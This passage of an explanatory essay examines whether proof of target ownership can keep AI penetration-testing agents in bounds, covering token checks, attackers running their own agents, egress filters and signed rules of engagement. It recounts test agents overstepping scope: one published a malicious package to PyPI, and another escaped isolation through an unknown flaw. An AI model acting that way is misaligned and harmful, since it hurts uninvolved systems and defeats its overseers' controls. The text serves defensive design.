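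On the manual route, the customer's explanation matters again. Someone with a false story would have to convince AWS's support staff instead of a model. That may well be harder, since an employee could contact the website's owner independently, but the protection would depend on the employee doing so. AWS doesn't publish a list of the evidence it accepts.

An attacker might also have stolen the password to a company's DNS account or taken over its web server. The token would then prove control but not permission. The company would already have a serious breach, and the check would add little protection. It would still protect other companies whose systems the attacker didn't control.

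### Attackers who run their own agents

Verification would not have stopped most of the documented attacks, because the attackers weren't using a hosted testing service. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign used a general coding agent, as did the attacker whose session logs OALABS recovered. These agents run commands on a machine that the user controls, and the user doesn't normally have to register a target.

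A developer could tell its coding agent to refuse offensive work until the user had placed a token on the target to prove ownership. But the agent would be running on the attacker's machine, where the attacker can interfere with its connections and the results it receives, so its check would be much weaker than one the vendor ran from its own network. The developer would also have to recognise every request that needed verification, including small tasks that seem harmless by themselves.

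A stricter developer could allow offensive work only in an environment it hosts, with a verified target and a filter on outgoing connections. That would probably have made the GTG-1002 campaign much harder to run through Claude, since a bank or a government agency wouldn't have placed a verification token for the attackers. But it would also make a flexible tool much more like AWS's product, and penetration testers often want to use their own software, work inside a client's network and keep the client's data away from third parties.

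A developer might reasonably require proof of target ownership only for its most dangerous models. Identity vetting already limits who can use those models, and a target check would add evidence about each job. Like vetting, it would not affect anyone using an open-weight model.

Vendors' ownership checks don't cover open-source testing tools that attackers run themselves. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AntiFox, an AI-powered penetration-testing tool, to search for credentials and break into victims' AWS accounts. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers abused AntiFox AI pentesting tool to steal credentials* (2026), the attackers ran their own copies on Alibaba Cloud servers, so no testing vendor could require a token proving that they owned the targets.

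AntiFox's developers could add an ownership check, but the program is open source, so users could edit the code to remove the check. It would still help honest testers catch mistakes. Amazon said that AWS's services had not been compromised and that the attackers had used credentials taken from customers' applications. Protecting those credentials would therefore have helped the victims more than any rule about testing tools.

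### Exercises that reach outsiders by accident

A token would have made no difference in Anthropic's four incidents, because the harm came from attacks on systems other than the intended targets. A filter that allowed connections only to the intended targets should have prevented all four. For example, when the test system shut down the research model's target, the filter would have stopped the model from connecting to any other system.

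The British institute's incident was more complicated because its agents needed to download tools. A list of permitted websites might have included the one where Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. The filter would then have needed to allow downloads while blocking uploads and messages. A tool such as OpenShell, which can restrict types of request, might have done this, but someone would have had to write suitable rules beforehand. These can be difficult to get right because many websites use similar requests for harmless searches and for posting content.

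Network limits helped less at OpenAI, where the agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. An agent can get past a list of permitted targets if the software enforcing it has a flaw, and models that are good at finding software flaws may find one there. A second control on a separate machine would make this harder, as would an alert when the agent repeatedly tries to reach something off the list, because people could then stop the test before the agent found a way through.

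### Bystanders on a shared service

Attacks sometimes harm people who were never targets. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, outside systems installed it automatically. Proof that an evaluator owned the intended target would not have shown who else might download the package. Blocking uploads to the public registry would have protected both the target and the outside systems.

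Even with a valid token, Fenwick's test could also affect bystanders. If the agent sent enough requests to slow the rented server, other shops on it might lose sales. If it entered the help-desk company's database, it might see messages from customers of dozens of unrelated businesses.

AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* promises not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws in good faith and within its rules. However, AWS keeps the right to act against research that targets other AWS customers' resources, including unauthorised access from one customer's environment to another's. A customer's consent therefore doesn't cover other customers of the same provider.

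OWASP's standard only recommends awareness of systems shared by several customers, while many of its other rules on scope are mandatory. This may be because the problem is hard. An outside agent usually can't tell which other businesses use a server, and the hosting company may not want to disclose it.

Testing a separate copy of the shop with invented orders would avoid much of the danger. Fenwick could use a test version of the payment service and leave out the help desk. The copy might lack flaws that exist only in the live system, but for routine testing that is often an acceptable drawback because uninvolved people aren't affected.

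### The cost to bounty hunters and internal teams

Ownership checks cause the most difficulty in bug-bounty work. If Fenwick ran a bounty programme, a researcher who followed its rules would have permission to test the shop but couldn't add a token to the domain. A product that required the token would turn the researcher away despite that permission.

AWS's manual route might work for the researcher, but waiting for support staff to review each target would suit a long contract better than an afternoon of bug hunting. Fenwick could place tokens for researchers itself, which might be practical for five researchers but would need an automated system for 5,000. A bounty platform might do this for many companies at once if the vendors of testing products agreed to trust it.

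Professional testers have an easier time because they can ask the client to place the token. This takes a few minutes and helps protect them from testing the wrong address. But it could spoil a test meant to surprise the client's security staff, since the people who manage the company's DNS records might notice the new entry. The client would need to tell at least one of them in advance.

Internal networks raise a different difficulty because organisations everywhere reuse the same ranges of private addresses. The address of Fenwick's stock database could also be the address of a printer in someone else's office, so an address identifies a machine only when the network is already known.

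AWS's private route confirms that a name leads to a private address, which helps show that the target isn't a public website. It doesn't show who owns the network. The customer's ability to connect the agent to that network is better evidence, but access doesn't prove permission there either. A contractor who maintains Fenwick's stock database may be able to reach its payroll system without the right to test it.

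Many internal devices have no web page or DNS record where anyone could put a token to prove ownership. A factory controller or an old cash register may be among the most important devices to test, yet its ownership may be among the hardest to prove. For these devices, the tester still needs an accurate inventory and a person at the organisation who can confirm what each address belongs to.

### Permission that software can check

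Some developers have begun to write test plans as files that software can read and enforce. Such a file could list permitted systems, forbidden actions and the hours of the test. An agent's controls could then check each action against the file without interpreting a contract.

OWASP's standard now has an optional template for machine-readable rules of engagement. Hinotoi-agent (2026) added examples of such rules in *docs*, a contribution that the project's maintainers accepted in April. A shared format would let a client write its rules once and use them with several testing products, but a dishonest user could fill in the same template for a stranger's website.

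A digital signature would make forgery harder. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular document, and it stops matching if anyone changes the document. If Fenwick signed its rules, a testing service could detect that someone had added another company's server to the list. An expiry date inside the signed rules would also limit how long the permission could be used.

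ROE Gate, a small project, applies part of this idea to individual actions. The user writes the rules of engagement in a file, and a separate program checks every action the agent proposes against them. If the program approves an action, it issues a signed token that expires after 30 seconds and works only once. The agent never has the signing key, so it shouldn't be able to approve its own actions. The program also records each decision for review.

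This could be a good way to keep an agent within rules set by an honest client. But the tokens show only that the program approved an action under a particular set of rules, not that the target's owner wrote them. ROE Gate's sample file names a company's security chief as the person who approved the test, and anyone writing such a file could type in a name.

The testing service would need to know that the signing key belonged to the owner before it could connect the rules to them. The owner could publish the matching public key in the domain's DNS records. Others could use that key to check a signature but not to create one. A bounty hunter could then present Fenwick's signed rules without controlling its domain, which would remove one of the main drawbacks of today's checks. Fenwick could also sign different rules for different researchers and withdraw each set separately.

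This design is only a possibility for now, and neither AWS nor Aikido describes it in its verification instructions. It would need to be widely supported to be useful to bounty hunters, because a company has little reason to sign rules that no testing product reads.

A signature would not show that the signer has the right to give permission. Fenwick's developer could sign a valid set of rules that included help.fenwick.example even if the help-desk company hadn't agreed to the test.
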